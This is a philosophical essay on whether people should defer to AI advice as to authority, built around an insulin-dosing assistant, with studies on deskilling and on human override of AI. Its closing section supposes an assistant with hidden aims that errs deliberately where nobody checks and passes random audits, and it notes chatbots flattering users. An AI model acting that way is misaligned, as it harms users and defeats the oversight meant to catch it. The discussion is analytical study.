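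She could consult a second AI, but she would then need a reason to trust that one, and consulting a third would only postpone the problem. Dworkin's theory has a similar difficulty. If a desire is her own because she approves of it on reflection, something must make that approval her own too, and appealing to a further approval raises the same question again. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of response. Structural accounts, such as Harry Frankfurt's, appeal to how a person's attitudes fit together. Procedural accounts appeal to how she came to have them, and the paper classifies Dworkin's as one of these.

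The procedural response suggests that the woman can trust the assistant without needing another adviser to approve each adviser, provided she formed her trust in a way that could have led her to distrust it instead. A month of meter readings meets that condition, even if the assistant explains some of them to her, as long as it isn't her only source. A user who can't check a much more capable AI at all is in a worse position.

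Insulin is a favourable case because the assistant can't influence the test of a good dose. By contrast, a man might follow an AI's advice about his friends for two years. It tells him which friendships are draining and helps him write the messages that end them. He now thinks his life is better, but he is judging by standards he partly learned from the AI, so his contentment is weaker evidence than the woman's readings. He could ask his sister, or look at what he wrote about those friends before he had the AI. Either might lead him to the same conclusion, but he would have some grounds for it that didn't come from the AI.

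### Whether people can still stop

A person may be free to stop deferring to an AI but no longer able to manage without it. Suppose that after a few years of following the assistant, the woman is so out of practice that she gets only 60 doses in 100 right on her own. Following it now gets her 35 more correct doses per 100 than she would get alone, up from 25. Deferring has therefore strengthened her reasons to defer and made it more dangerous to stop.

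The best-known evidence that this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) examines four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to detect polyps. After that, the date of a patient's examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

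The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

The study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the detection of advanced growths didn't significantly decline, which is hard to reconcile with a real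 loss of skill. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations even with the AI's help. Perhaps the AI didn't fully make up for any skill they had lost, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for the patients they saw.

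Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work. If so, the effect might fade in people who stop deferring. However, the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial therefore shows less about people who depend on their AI, as the woman does.

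Controlled experiments give clearer evidence of a short-term effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants could use an AI for 12 fraction problems, then lost access without warning for the last three. They got 57% of those three right, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more problems.

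The first experiment was flawed because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants could pass that test with the AI's help. When they repeated the experiment with an unaided test at the start, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found 76% against 89%. In the second experiment, participants who said they mostly asked for answers got 65% right afterwards, while those who asked for hints or clarifications got 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't establish what caused the difference.

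Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after about ten minutes with an AI, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar effect with logic puzzles, where participants who had asked for AI help did worse without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better in mathematics practice but worse afterwards on their own. A tutor that guided students through the work largely prevented this harm. The same paper cautions that results like these don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

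The evidence is more worrying for people who haven't yet learned the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers completed tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a later quiz about the library and weren't significantly faster on average. Some of them still learned a good deal, mainly those who asked the AI conceptual questions or asked it for explanations.

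A patient who has followed an assistant since her diagnosis may be like the developers who let the AI write their code. She has no old skill to return to, and telling her she is free to stop would mean little if she can't work out a dose. But she could revise her choice without having to manage alone, by switching to another tested assistant or by keeping a dosing plan from her clinic and a number to call.

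The woman in the example could do more than that by working out the dose herself one evening a week and writing it down before she looks at the assistant's answer. She would still inject the dose the assistant names, so the exercise would take a few minutes without making her doses less accurate. After a year she would have 52 calculations of her own to compare with her meter readings, and she would know whether she was still right 70% of the time.

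## Believing an AI and doing what it says

On evenings when the woman practises, she may write "larger" on her sheet and then inject the smaller dose. We would naturally say that she believes the assistant, which sounds much more harmless than obeying it. Hurd relies on this kind of difference when she holds that a command gives nobody a reason to act, but that a good source can give people reasons for belief. The thesis that an AI can only advise depends on the same difference. If taking someone's word is just as irrational as obeying an order, advice is no safer a role for an AI than command.

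### Hurd's parallel dilemma

Hurd tests her position by rewriting her argument about commands as an argument about advice. Her new argument starts from the assumption that advice bars people from considering any evidence against it. They then have no use for the evidence in its favour either, so they can consider only the fact that somebody gave the advice. If that fact alone could make a belief rational, any belief would be rational once somebody advised it, including the belief that it will snow in Ecuador. That is absurd, so a rational belief needs some other support, and beliefs that people form on advice are irrational because they have none.

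Hurd rejects the opening supposition. People who give advice normally expect the hearer to consider it along with everything else she knows. But common sense might be wrong about this, so Hurd looks at four ways advice could shut out other evidence.

One objection is that advice is a judgment about the evidence, not part of it, so a person can only accept or reject it. Hurd replies that a well-placed person's judgment is itself evidence. A weather forecast gives people a reason to expect rain, even though it doesn't change the chance of rain.

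The legal philosopher Donald Regan suggests that if advice sums up the evidence, anyone who adds it to that evidence counts the same thing twice. On this view, a client who has read that a will needs two witnesses should not become more confident when her lawyer tells her the same. Hurd answers that by this standard nobody could use both a thermometer reading and the ice on a lake as evidence of cold weather, since the same cold causes both.

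A person can weigh an AI's advice alongside other evidence, but there is still a danger of counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a woman with diabetes and her AI assistant each calculate her insulin dose from the same meter reading. If she had fruit juice on her finger when she tested her blood, the reading was too high and both doses will be too large. When the two answers agree, she can be more confident about the arithmetic, but she knows no more about her blood sugar. She can give their agreement less weight without ignoring either answer.

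Deliberation has to stop somewhere, so advice that settles a question excludes any evidence a longer inquiry would have found. Hurd accepts this, but points out that the same is true of any other evidence that settles a question.

The hardest case is a patient who knows nothing about medicine, whose physician tells her that only a particular diet will save her life. She has no other evidence and can't assess his. Hurd thinks that even here the physician hasn't given her a reason to ignore anything. She is following a rule of thumb for every inquiry, to stop looking once the evidence is good enough compared with whatever else one might find. Seeing a bumblebee fly settles just as conclusively whether bumblebees can fly. If the patient later learns that the diet is dangerous for people with her kidney condition, she can take that into account.

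This seems right about the patient, but it makes advice look more like command. Raz also allows people to think about the merits of a command, and Hurd objected that this would be pointless because it couldn't change what they did. The patient's thinking would be almost as pointless, since she knows so little about medicine. If she can rationally rely completely on her physician, a defender of authority will ask why people can't rationally rely completely on a wise commander.

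### Whether the two stand or fall together

Benjamin McMyler takes up this question in *Theoretical Anarchism*. Like Wolff, he distinguishes obeying from complying, and he thinks people obey only when they suspend their own judgment about what to do. The anarchist holds that suspending one's judgment means no longer responding to reasons, so nobody could have a reason to do it.

McMyler then applies this to belief. A climate scientist tells a man that global warming is happening and is largely caused by human activity, although his own experience suggests that temperatures are falling. She wants him to take her word for it rather than assess an argument. If he treats her statement as one more piece of evidence and reaches his own conclusion, he believes what she says but, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe put it, he doesn't believe her. If the anarchist's argument works, nobody could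 have a reason to believe her in this fuller sense either. McMyler thinks that most epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, accept this without saying so, while most political philosophers reject anarchism about action. He concludes that one group or the other should change its mind unless belief and action differ in some relevant way.

One difference Anscombe suggested between obeying and believing is that a soldier can obey an order he thinks is mistaken, but nobody can accept a statement she thinks is false. McMyler replies that a soldier who obeys an order to cease fire doesn't also decide to keep firing. He only thinks that ceasing fire would have been a mistake without the order, and belief can work the same way. When a friend insists that something wildly improbable happened to her, a person may believe her while admitting that he would never have believed it without her word.

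Anscombe also observed that a person in authority can make an action right by deciding on it, but nobody can make a belief true by stating it. If a group appoints someone to choose which side of the road everyone will drive on, driving on the right becomes correct once she chooses it. McMyler accepts this for coordination problems but thinks much authority is different. For example, an arbitrator has to find out whether somebody broke a contract, and that was already true or false before she ruled.

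However, this reply doesn't remove a difference between obeying the arbitrator and believing her. The losing party may give her ruling all the weight it deserves as evidence, still conclude that he broke no contract, and pay because he agreed to accept her decision. But once he has reached that conclusion after considering everything, he can't also accept her finding as true.

He pays because he agreed to, but an AI whose only credential is its record gives its user no such reason. If the woman gives the assistant's record its full weight and still concludes that the larger dose is right, perhaps because she has started taking steroid tablets, she has no further reason to inject the smaller one. So a person who weighs evidence well has reason to follow such an AI only when she has reason to believe it.

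### Replacing one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski defends authority over belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. McMyler (2014) explains in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* that she models it on Raz's theory of authority over action. An authority's belief gives other people a reason to believe the same thing, and this reason replaces their own reasons instead of adding to them. A person may treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that doing so is more likely than working things out herself to give her beliefs that survive her own reflection. For example, a man who can't find a lecture room might follow a group of people he knows are going to the lecture. Zagzebski also uses Raz's argument about track records.

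McMyler agrees that authority over belief exists but doubts that it works by replacing reasons. Raz's exclusionary reasons affect which reasons people act on. People can decide that, but they can't decide in the same way which reasons to base a belief on. The woman can decide to ignore her calculation when she picks up the syringe. But if she asks herself which dose is right, only evidence about the doses can answer the question, and deciding to ignore her calculation doesn't give her any. She can remember that her calculations are wrong 30% of the time, but that is ordinary evidence about how much weight to give this one.

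If this is correct, setting one's own reasons aside is easier to make sense of in action than in belief. That counts against views like Hurd's, which treat belief as the unproblematic case.

Other objections, several of which Lange describes, concern the results of replacing one's own reasons with an authority's opinions. An authority may have missed something that a layperson knows. Jennifer Lackey argues that replacement can trap people in irrational or corrupt communities. A member of a sect who has replaced all her own reasons with its leader's opinions has no way left to tell that he is misleading her. Katherine Dormandy and others object that replacement detaches people from their own grounds for belief and can leave them worse off. Lackey and Dormandy both defend total evidence views, on which a person adds an authority's word to her other reasons.

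The woman's sheet of paper shows one advantage of keeping those reasons. If she still treats her calculation as evidence, she has a disagreement with the assistant to explain, and in the morning she may find that she counted 60 grams of carbohydrate instead of 40. She would have no reason to look at the sheet again if the assistant's answer had replaced her calculation.

Zagzebski could reply that people who keep their own reasons give them too much weight. The woman does this when she acts on her feelings of certainty, and as a result she gets 36 fewer doses right in every 1,000. She may well find it easier to ignore her calculation than to give it only a little weight. But that is a reason to adopt a rule about what to inject, which she can follow without changing how she weighs the evidence.

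### Artificial authorities

Zagzebski applies her account to thermometers and satellite navigation as well as to people. McMyler objects that a driver who follows her navigation system isn't obeying it, even if she ignores her own ideas about the route, because she isn't submitting to another agent.

*No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) summarises the conflict with which Rico Hauswald begins his account of what he calls artificial epistemic authorities. On the standard view, an epistemic authority knows or understands much more than a novice does. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, seem to lack beliefs and therefore knowledge, yet people relate to them much as novices relate to experts. Philosophers could deny that the models are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or change the standard view, as Hauswald does. He says that deferring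 to a language model means treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to justify believing what they suggest. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably connected with the truth.

Mizrahi objects that language models can't take responsibility for what they produce, and that they are "bullshit machines", which roughly means that they produce text without concern for whether it is true. Hauswald replied in 2026 with *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* That is a good question, since a thermometer can be reliable without concern for truth. If the insulin assistant gets 95 doses in 100 right, its lack of concern is a reason to keep testing it, but doesn't make its record worse evidence. Responsibility is a more serious problem. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that machine "assertions" can justify belief or action only where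 people accept responsibility for them.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise takes more than accuracy. They use virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's intellectual abilities, and say that experts need understanding and abilities that AI systems don't have. But when a person successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking, the two together can be an expert and an authority. On this view, people might have an obligation to believe a doctor who uses dosing software well, but not to believe the software.

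Even if this is right, the assistant's record is still strong evidence about tonight's dose. Understanding matters more when conditions change. A doctor who knows why steroids raise blood sugar can adjust the dose when a patient starts taking them, while software that only fits past cases may keep recommending the old dose. *Experts or Authorities?* is about highly accurate predictive systems, and its argument is harder to apply to current chatbots, which can explain the effect of steroids and suggest an adjustment.

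Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that revising the definition of authority helps people decide when to rely on AI. He suggests reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human giving testimony, while keeping track of the differences. For example, language models tend to flatter their users, so someone who would discount praise from a human flatterer should also discount it from a chatbot.

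Lange gives more specific guidance. He thinks people should defer by default to an AI system with a well-established advantage over them, but should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

1. The question is outside the area in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees with it.
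4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

For the woman with diabetes, these might be a fever, a run of unexplained high readings, a nurse at the clinic who recommends the other dose, and the steroid tablets. Her own calculation isn't enough, because she is much less reliable than the assistant and her calculation usually uses no information it lacks. So on an ordinary evening, Lange and Zagzebski would agree on what she should believe about the dose. They disagree about what she should do with her own reasons, and this disagreement matters most when something has gone wrong.

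Lange expects his approach to preserve people's skills, because they must stay alert to these situations. That seems optimistic, since a user could check for fever every evening for ten years and still forget how to calculate a dose. Lange also thinks few current AI systems easily meet his requirements, which include sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to notice when they should stop deferring, though he thinks some narrowly focused medical imaging systems come close.

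This work is about what people should believe, which doesn't always settle what they should do. Suppose that on another evening the assistant recommends the larger dose, but the woman calculates that she needs the smaller one. She accepts that the larger dose is 89% likely to be the one that would bring her blood sugar into range. If she takes it and it is too much, she may have a dangerous low while asleep. If she takes the smaller dose and it is too little, she will have high blood sugar for a few hours. Unless the assistant has already allowed for this difference in harm, she should take the smaller dose if she thinks the low would be more than about eight times as bad as the high. She can do so and still believe that the assistant is probably right about her blood sugar.

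### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Most people would accept a stranger's word about when a train leaves, but not about whether it is wrong to eat meat. Wolff makes a similar distinction. He says a person can learn about moral obligations from others only as a mathematician learns from other mathematicians, by hearing arguments and recognizing that they are valid, and not as we learn from an explorer, by accepting reports of things we cannot see for ourselves.

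*Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority*, a forthcoming essay, describes several philosophers who share this reluctance. Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend says so. Eleanor may be right, but she doesn't understand why, so she won't know how to apply her belief to new cases. Robert Howell thinks people's moral beliefs should express their character in a way their other beliefs needn't, and that moral beliefs taken from someone else bypass it. Roger Crisp writes that it is arguably defective for an adult to rely on testimony, even once, to form a view on such an important question.

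The essay traces much of this to a worry, which it also finds in Wolff, that people who defer avoid responsibility for what they believe and do. It answers with an argument from Anscombe's lecture "Authority in Morals". Deferring is itself something people do, so they can do it well or badly and are responsible for it. Anscombe compares conscience to memory. Everyone has to rely on memory, but it would be foolish to treat one's own memory as the final word about the past. Someone who can't remember whether she went to a meeting in December should check the minutes. Similarly, a student, Evan, who finds the arguments for and against vegetarianism equally strong can reasonably ask his professor and accept her answer. His classmate Devan, who hasn't done the reading, accepts the same answer out of laziness. *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* criticises Devan for laziness, not for relying on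 the professor.

Anscombe also denies that anyone can hand over a decision completely, writing that one "can hardly escape being one's own pilot". A financial adviser can tell his client that a launderette in a certain place would make her wealthy, but he can't give her the aim of becoming wealthy. Anyone who follows instructions has to connect them to her own aims and apply them to her own situation.

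This answers the worry about responsibility well, but it doesn't deal with Eleanor's lack of understanding. Evan has the same problem. He deferred responsibly, but if somebody offers him oysters that evening, he won't know whether the professor's reasons apply to them. Anscombe herself thinks people learn morality mainly by practice, as they learn mathematics by working through proofs.

If Evan's adviser were an AI, he could ask it about the oysters too, and he might act well for years without understanding much about why. On Howell's view, Evan would still lack something important, because his good behaviour wouldn't come from his own virtues. Even if only his behaviour matters, he needs a way to tell when the AI gives bad moral advice. Anscombe points out that people need some moral judgment of their own to recognise whose advice is reliable. The woman with diabetes can check the assistant's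 doses against her meter, but Evan can check the AI's moral advice only against cases where he can see the answer himself. He will probably have fewer of these if he always asks the AI.

### From the screen to the syringe

If the woman takes tonight's directive as advice, she gets from the message to the injection in five steps:

1. "Take the smaller dose" appears on her screen.
2. She knows the assistant's record, so she treats the message as evidence that the smaller dose is right.
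3. She weighs it against her own calculation and comes to believe that the smaller dose is right.
4. She wants her blood sugar in range and sees no stronger reason against this dose, so she concludes that she ought to take it.
5. She injects it.

The assistant supplies only the message, and she could stop at any later step. She wouldn't treat the message as evidence if she saw that the assistant had used her husband's profile. On the 78 evenings in 1,000 when she disagrees and feels certain, she treats it as evidence but doesn't believe it. She might believe it but see a stronger reason against the dose, for example when she fears a low in the night. Or she might conclude that she ought to inject the dose but still put it off because she hates needles. Philosophers call this weakness of will and usually consider it irrational.

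Whether she can rationally disobey an assistant she believes is right therefore depends on what she believes it is right about. If she believes only that the smaller dose will bring her blood sugar closest to its target, she can rationally take a different dose, because she may have other aims. If she believes that the smaller dose is the one she has most reason to take, all things considered, she can't. Hurd objects that people who obey commands act against the balance of reasons as they see it. The woman would be doing the same if she took a different dose, so the principle Hurd uses against obedience requires her to do what the assistant told her to do.

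So a user who accepts the AI's advice about what she ought to do, and acts rationally, behaves just like a user who obeys its orders. Restricting the AI to advice doesn't give her any more reason to choose differently. If the designers want people to make more of their own decisions, having the AI give fewer recommendations would probably work better than having it phrase them more politely.

People can also do what an AI says without believing it. If the woman commits in the morning to taking the assistant's dose, she may inject it on one of the 78 evenings even though she feels sure it is wrong.

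Advice and commands can lead the woman to inject the same dose, so the difference must lie in her reasons for injecting it and in whether she owes it to anyone to do so. Suppose the clinic discovers that it miscounted the results and that the assistant is right only 60 times in 100. If she has been taking its messages as advice, she should go back to her own calculations, which are right 70 times in 100. Raz would agree, since the assistant would no longer pass his test of authority. But if she had promised her doctor to take whichever dose the assistant named, the discovery might not automatically cancel the promise. She should ring the doctor, who, unlike the assistant, can release her from it.

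## What changes as AI becomes more capable than its users

If the assistant turns out to be worse than the woman thought, she can go back to her own calculations. It is more likely to get better, which could either weaken the paradox of authority or make it worse. An assistant that is nearly always right will hardly ever tell her to take the wrong dose, but her own judgment will also have less to contribute as the capability gap widens.

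### Four versions of the assistant

Suppose the woman is still right 70% of the time, while successive versions of the assistant are right 80%, 95%, 99% and 99.9% of the time. As before, her mistakes are independent of the assistant's, and there are only two doses to choose from, so they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. In 1,000 evenings with the 80% version, the assistant alone is right on 240 (80% of the 300 on which she is wrong), and she alone is right on 140 (20% of the other 700).

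Now suppose she overrules the assistant in a share *t* of the disagreements in which it is wrong, and in a share *f* of those in which it is right. She gains 140*t* correct doses and loses 240*f*, so she comes out ahead only if *t*/*f* is greater than 240/140, or about 1.7. If the assistant's accuracy is *a* and hers is *h*, the general condition is:

*t*/*f* > *a*(1 − *h*) / ((1 − *a*)*h*)

The right-hand side is the assistant's odds of being right divided by hers. Her odds stay at 7 to 3, while the assistant's go from 4 to 1 up to 999 to 1, so the threshold rises steeply.

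| Assistant's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 | She is right in | *t*/*f* must exceed | Correct doses if she always follows it | Correct doses if she overrules it when certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 380 | 140 | 1.7 | 800 | 836 |
| 95% | 320 | 35 | 8.1 | 950 | 914 |
| 99% | 304 | 7 | 42 | 990 | 935 |
| 99.9% | 300 | 0.7 | 428 | 999 | 939 |

The last column assumes that she feels certain in 60% of the disagreements where she is right and 20% of those where she is wrong, as she did with the 95% version, so *t*/*f* is 3. Acting on this feeling gives her 36 more correct doses with the 80% version but 36 fewer with the 95% version, although the feeling is equally strong evidence in both cases. She would break even with an assistant that is right 87.5% of the time.

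She also loses much of the benefit of each improvement. Moving from the 95% version to the 99.9% version would give her 49 more correct doses per 1,000 if she always followed it, but only about 25 more if she kept overruling it when she felt certain.

Raz's track-record argument therefore depends on the size of the gap. Below 87.5%, the woman does better by treating the assistant's answers as advice and sometimes rejecting them. Above that, she does better by treating them as binding, unless she can learn to give her own certainty less weight.

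### What she knows and the assistant doesn't

Overriding the assistant can still be justified when the threshold is high, because some signs almost never appear when the assistant is right. If she sees her husband's name at the top of the screen, for example, *f* is close to zero and *t*/*f* can exceed 428.

Few signs are that good. Suppose one of them gives a false alarm in only 1 in 100 of the disagreements in which the assistant is right. With the 99% version, she would lose about 3 correct doses in 1,000 evenings by acting on the sign, so it is worth acting on if it catches half of the assistant's 7 mistakes. With the 99.9% version, she would still lose about 3 correct doses, but there would be less than one mistake to catch, so she should ignore the sign even if it catches every mistake.

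She can also tell the assistant what she knows. If she mentions her steroid tablets and it changes its answer, they may no longer disagree. If the answer stays the same, either the tablets matter less than she thought or the assistant can't take them into account, and a capable assistant could tell her which. The information only she has is then mostly what she doesn't think to mention.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a related result about sources that are calibrated, meaning that when they are 80% confident, they are right 80% of the time. If a rule for combining their answers is guaranteed to do no worse than the least accurate source, whatever the pattern of their mistakes, it must essentially always defer to the same source. The exception is when another source is fully certain. A calibrated source is never wrong when it is fully certain, and the woman's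 feeling of certainty doesn't meet that standard.

The theorem allows her to do better if she knows how her mistakes and the assistant's are related. They probably aren't independent, since both start from the same meter reading. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises the same problem about research, where people and AI systems may rely on the same literature and data. If all 50 of the 95% version's mistakes come on evenings when she is wrong too, she is never right when they disagree. She should then worry more when they agree, since that is the only time it is wrong. If all 50 come on evenings when she is right, *t*/*f* has to exceed 6 instead of 8.1. But with the 99.9% version, *t*/*f* still has to exceed 300 even with this most favourable pattern.

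### How well people override AI

Experiments suggest that people are often bad at combining their own judgment with an AI's. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of them on older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination outperformed the person by 0.46 when the person was better alone, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

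In one of these experiments, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers with 69%. But in classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

The same researchers now use AI agents to find and analyse new studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same. People performed 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the systems in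 it are probably weaker than the ones people use today.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, state the override condition in a form that researchers can measure directly. Their condition, which they call Human Correction, is that the AI must be wrong more often than right in the cases where the final decision follows the person against the AI. They prove that if the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never rejects an answer they both gave, the pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if this condition holds. The condition covers what the psychologist Paul Meehl called broken-leg cases, after his example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema when the person using it knows he has just broken his leg.

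In seven studies, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was simulated in five of them. In the four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the final decisions were less accurate than the AI. In the other three, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, and the final decisions were more accurate than either alone. In one of the first four, radiologists reading knee scans were right 76% of the time alone and the AI was right 80% of the time, but the final decisions were right only 77% of the time. When the radiologists kept their own answer despite the AI's disagreement, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times.

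In the four failures, clinicians lost accuracy mainly by overruling the AI too often. Campagner and his co-authors describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in their own counts, clinicians who had the right answer kept it against a mistaken AI at least 84% of the time. Clinicians who had the wrong answer also kept it against a correct AI between 59% and 84% of the time.

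Other experiments have found that people defer to AI too easily. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes one in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI suggested wrong answers. In another, recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. So we can't assume that people will become better at overriding AI as it improves, or even that they will override it less often.

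*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the papers behind the 2024 result. It found that people and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the AI explained its answers and participants also learned how their decisions turned out. Explanations without that feedback were associated with worse results. This comparison is between different studies, so it is only tentative evidence that feedback caused the difference.

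The woman gets feedback from her meter. But she has to see an assistant fail to learn when it fails, and she would see the 99.9% version fail about once in 1,000 evenings.

The assistant itself may be a better source of warnings. In an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), every AI was right 66% of the time, but people made better decisions with the AIs whose stated confidence better indicated when they were wrong. Suppose the 99% version marks 20 answers in 1,000 as doubtful, and these include all 10 of its mistakes. If the woman is still right 70% of the time on those evenings, she should treat the marks as a reason to overrule the assistant and use her own calculation on all 20. That would give her 994 correct doses, compared with 990 if she always followed the assistant.

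### What happens to Hurd's dilemma

Hurd's short argument is that a correct command adds nothing and a person shouldn't follow a mistaken one. This is equally true of the 80% and 99.9% versions of the assistant, but "ignore the mistaken ones" is no longer usable guidance with the 99.9% version. About once a week, the woman disagrees with the 80% version and is right, so it makes sense for her to look for its mistakes. With the 99.9% version, this happens about once in four years, and for each of those evenings there are 428 on which she disagrees just as sincerely and is wrong. The mistakes that remain will probably also be harder to spot, because the developers will have fixed the obvious ones first. They may be like those of Hurd's calculator, which went wrong only on hard sums.

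The paradox concerns commands that go against the balance of reasons as the hearer sees it. If the woman knows the 99.9% version's record and gives it full weight, such commands become very rare, because the directive nearly always changes how she sees the balance. To that extent, a wider gap dissolves Hurd's paradox. But she will then inject whatever dose the assistant names, practically every evening for years. An observer couldn't tell whether she was taking advice or obeying orders, and after a while she might not be sure either.

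The gap makes the problem harder for Wolff. If the woman always insists on her own answer, she gives up 100 correct doses per 1,000 with the 80% version, 250 with the 95% version and 299 with the 99.9% version. She is wrong only 300 times, so the loss can never exceed 300, and most of it is already there at 95%. The benefit of checking, however, continues to shrink. Even if she could overrule the assistant only when it was wrong, she would gain 35 correct doses with the 95% version and fewer than one with the 99.9% version. Wolff could still say that her duty never depended on getting more doses right, but he would be asking her to deliberate every evening for almost no practical benefit.

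### Whether she can know that it is reliable

So far the woman has known exactly how accurate each version is. Raz thinks something can have authority over people only if they can know that it meets his conditions. Otherwise their belief in its authority is "haphazard". He also expects people to inquire more carefully when they have more to gain from following it. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) gives three reasons to doubt that people can know that something meets Raz's conditions.

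One objection is that Raz's test supports the wrong attitude. If the woman gets more doses right by treating the assistant's directives as binding, she has a reason to act as if it had authority, but Placani argues that this isn't yet a reason to believe that it does. People often act on assumptions they don't believe, as scientists do when they work with a theory they suspect is false. Raz could reply that, on his theory, having authority consists largely in meeting the test's conditions, so evidence that the assistant meets them is evidence of its authority. Placani's objection is more persuasive to readers who already think, as Darwall does, that authority takes more than good results.

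Placani's second reason concerns the value of deciding for oneself. Raz admits that people sometimes can't compare this value with that of deciding correctly, and that it may then be undetermined whether they are subject to authority. A more accurate AI wouldn't help them compare the two. For example, a student who can't say how much it matters to choose her own career won't find out by learning that the AI's accuracy has improved from 95% to 99%.

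The third reason is the most important for AI. A person needs some idea of what she has most reason to do before she can tell whether an authority brings her closer to doing it, and Raz says little about how she would get that idea. In Placani's example, a yacht club's board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member may not know which considerations the board weighed or how heavily, and members with different values would judge the result differently. This problem largely doesn't arise with insulin because people mostly agree on what a good blood sugar reading is.

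Even when everyone agrees on the standard, it takes many tests to confirm that a source is very accurate. To be 95% confident that an assistant is wrong less than 5% of the time, the woman would need to see about 60 doses in a row without a mistake. For 1% she would need about 300, and for 0.1% about 3,000, which would take more than eight years at one dose an evening. A clinic with 3,000 patients could collect that many in one night. The user of a highly capable AI therefore depends on institutions to learn how reliable it has been, much as she depends on the AI for the answer.

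The person marking the assistant's answers may also be less accurate than the assistant. Suppose a specialist who is right 98% of the time marks 1,000 answers from the 99.9% version. She will mark about 21 of them wrong, and in 20 of those cases the mistake will be hers. The assistant will appear to be about 98% accurate, and anyone who looks only at her marks will conclude that it is no better than she is. Later blood sugar readings can reveal the specialist's mistakes, but many questions have no comparable check.

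### Accuracy and aims

A record of right answers is also weak evidence of a source's aims. Suppose two pharmacists each fill 99 in 100 prescriptions correctly. The first occasionally makes a mistake, while the second swaps an expensive drug for a cheap one when a customer seems too confused to notice. Their records are the same, and an alert customer may even be safer with the second, but nobody should trust him the way they trust the first.

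The same distinction applies to AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) separates an AI system's mistakes from its attempts at unauthorised actions and from its pursuit of a strategy that nobody approved. If an assistant had aims like the second pharmacist's, its wrong answers would occur where they served those aims, and perhaps where nobody was likely to check, rather than at random.

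The random samples give some protection, because the clinic chooses which evenings to examine only after the assistant has answered. But if the assistant gave one deliberately wrong dose in every 1,000, about nine in ten samples of 100 evenings would include no wrong dose. It could pass every monthly test for most of a year.

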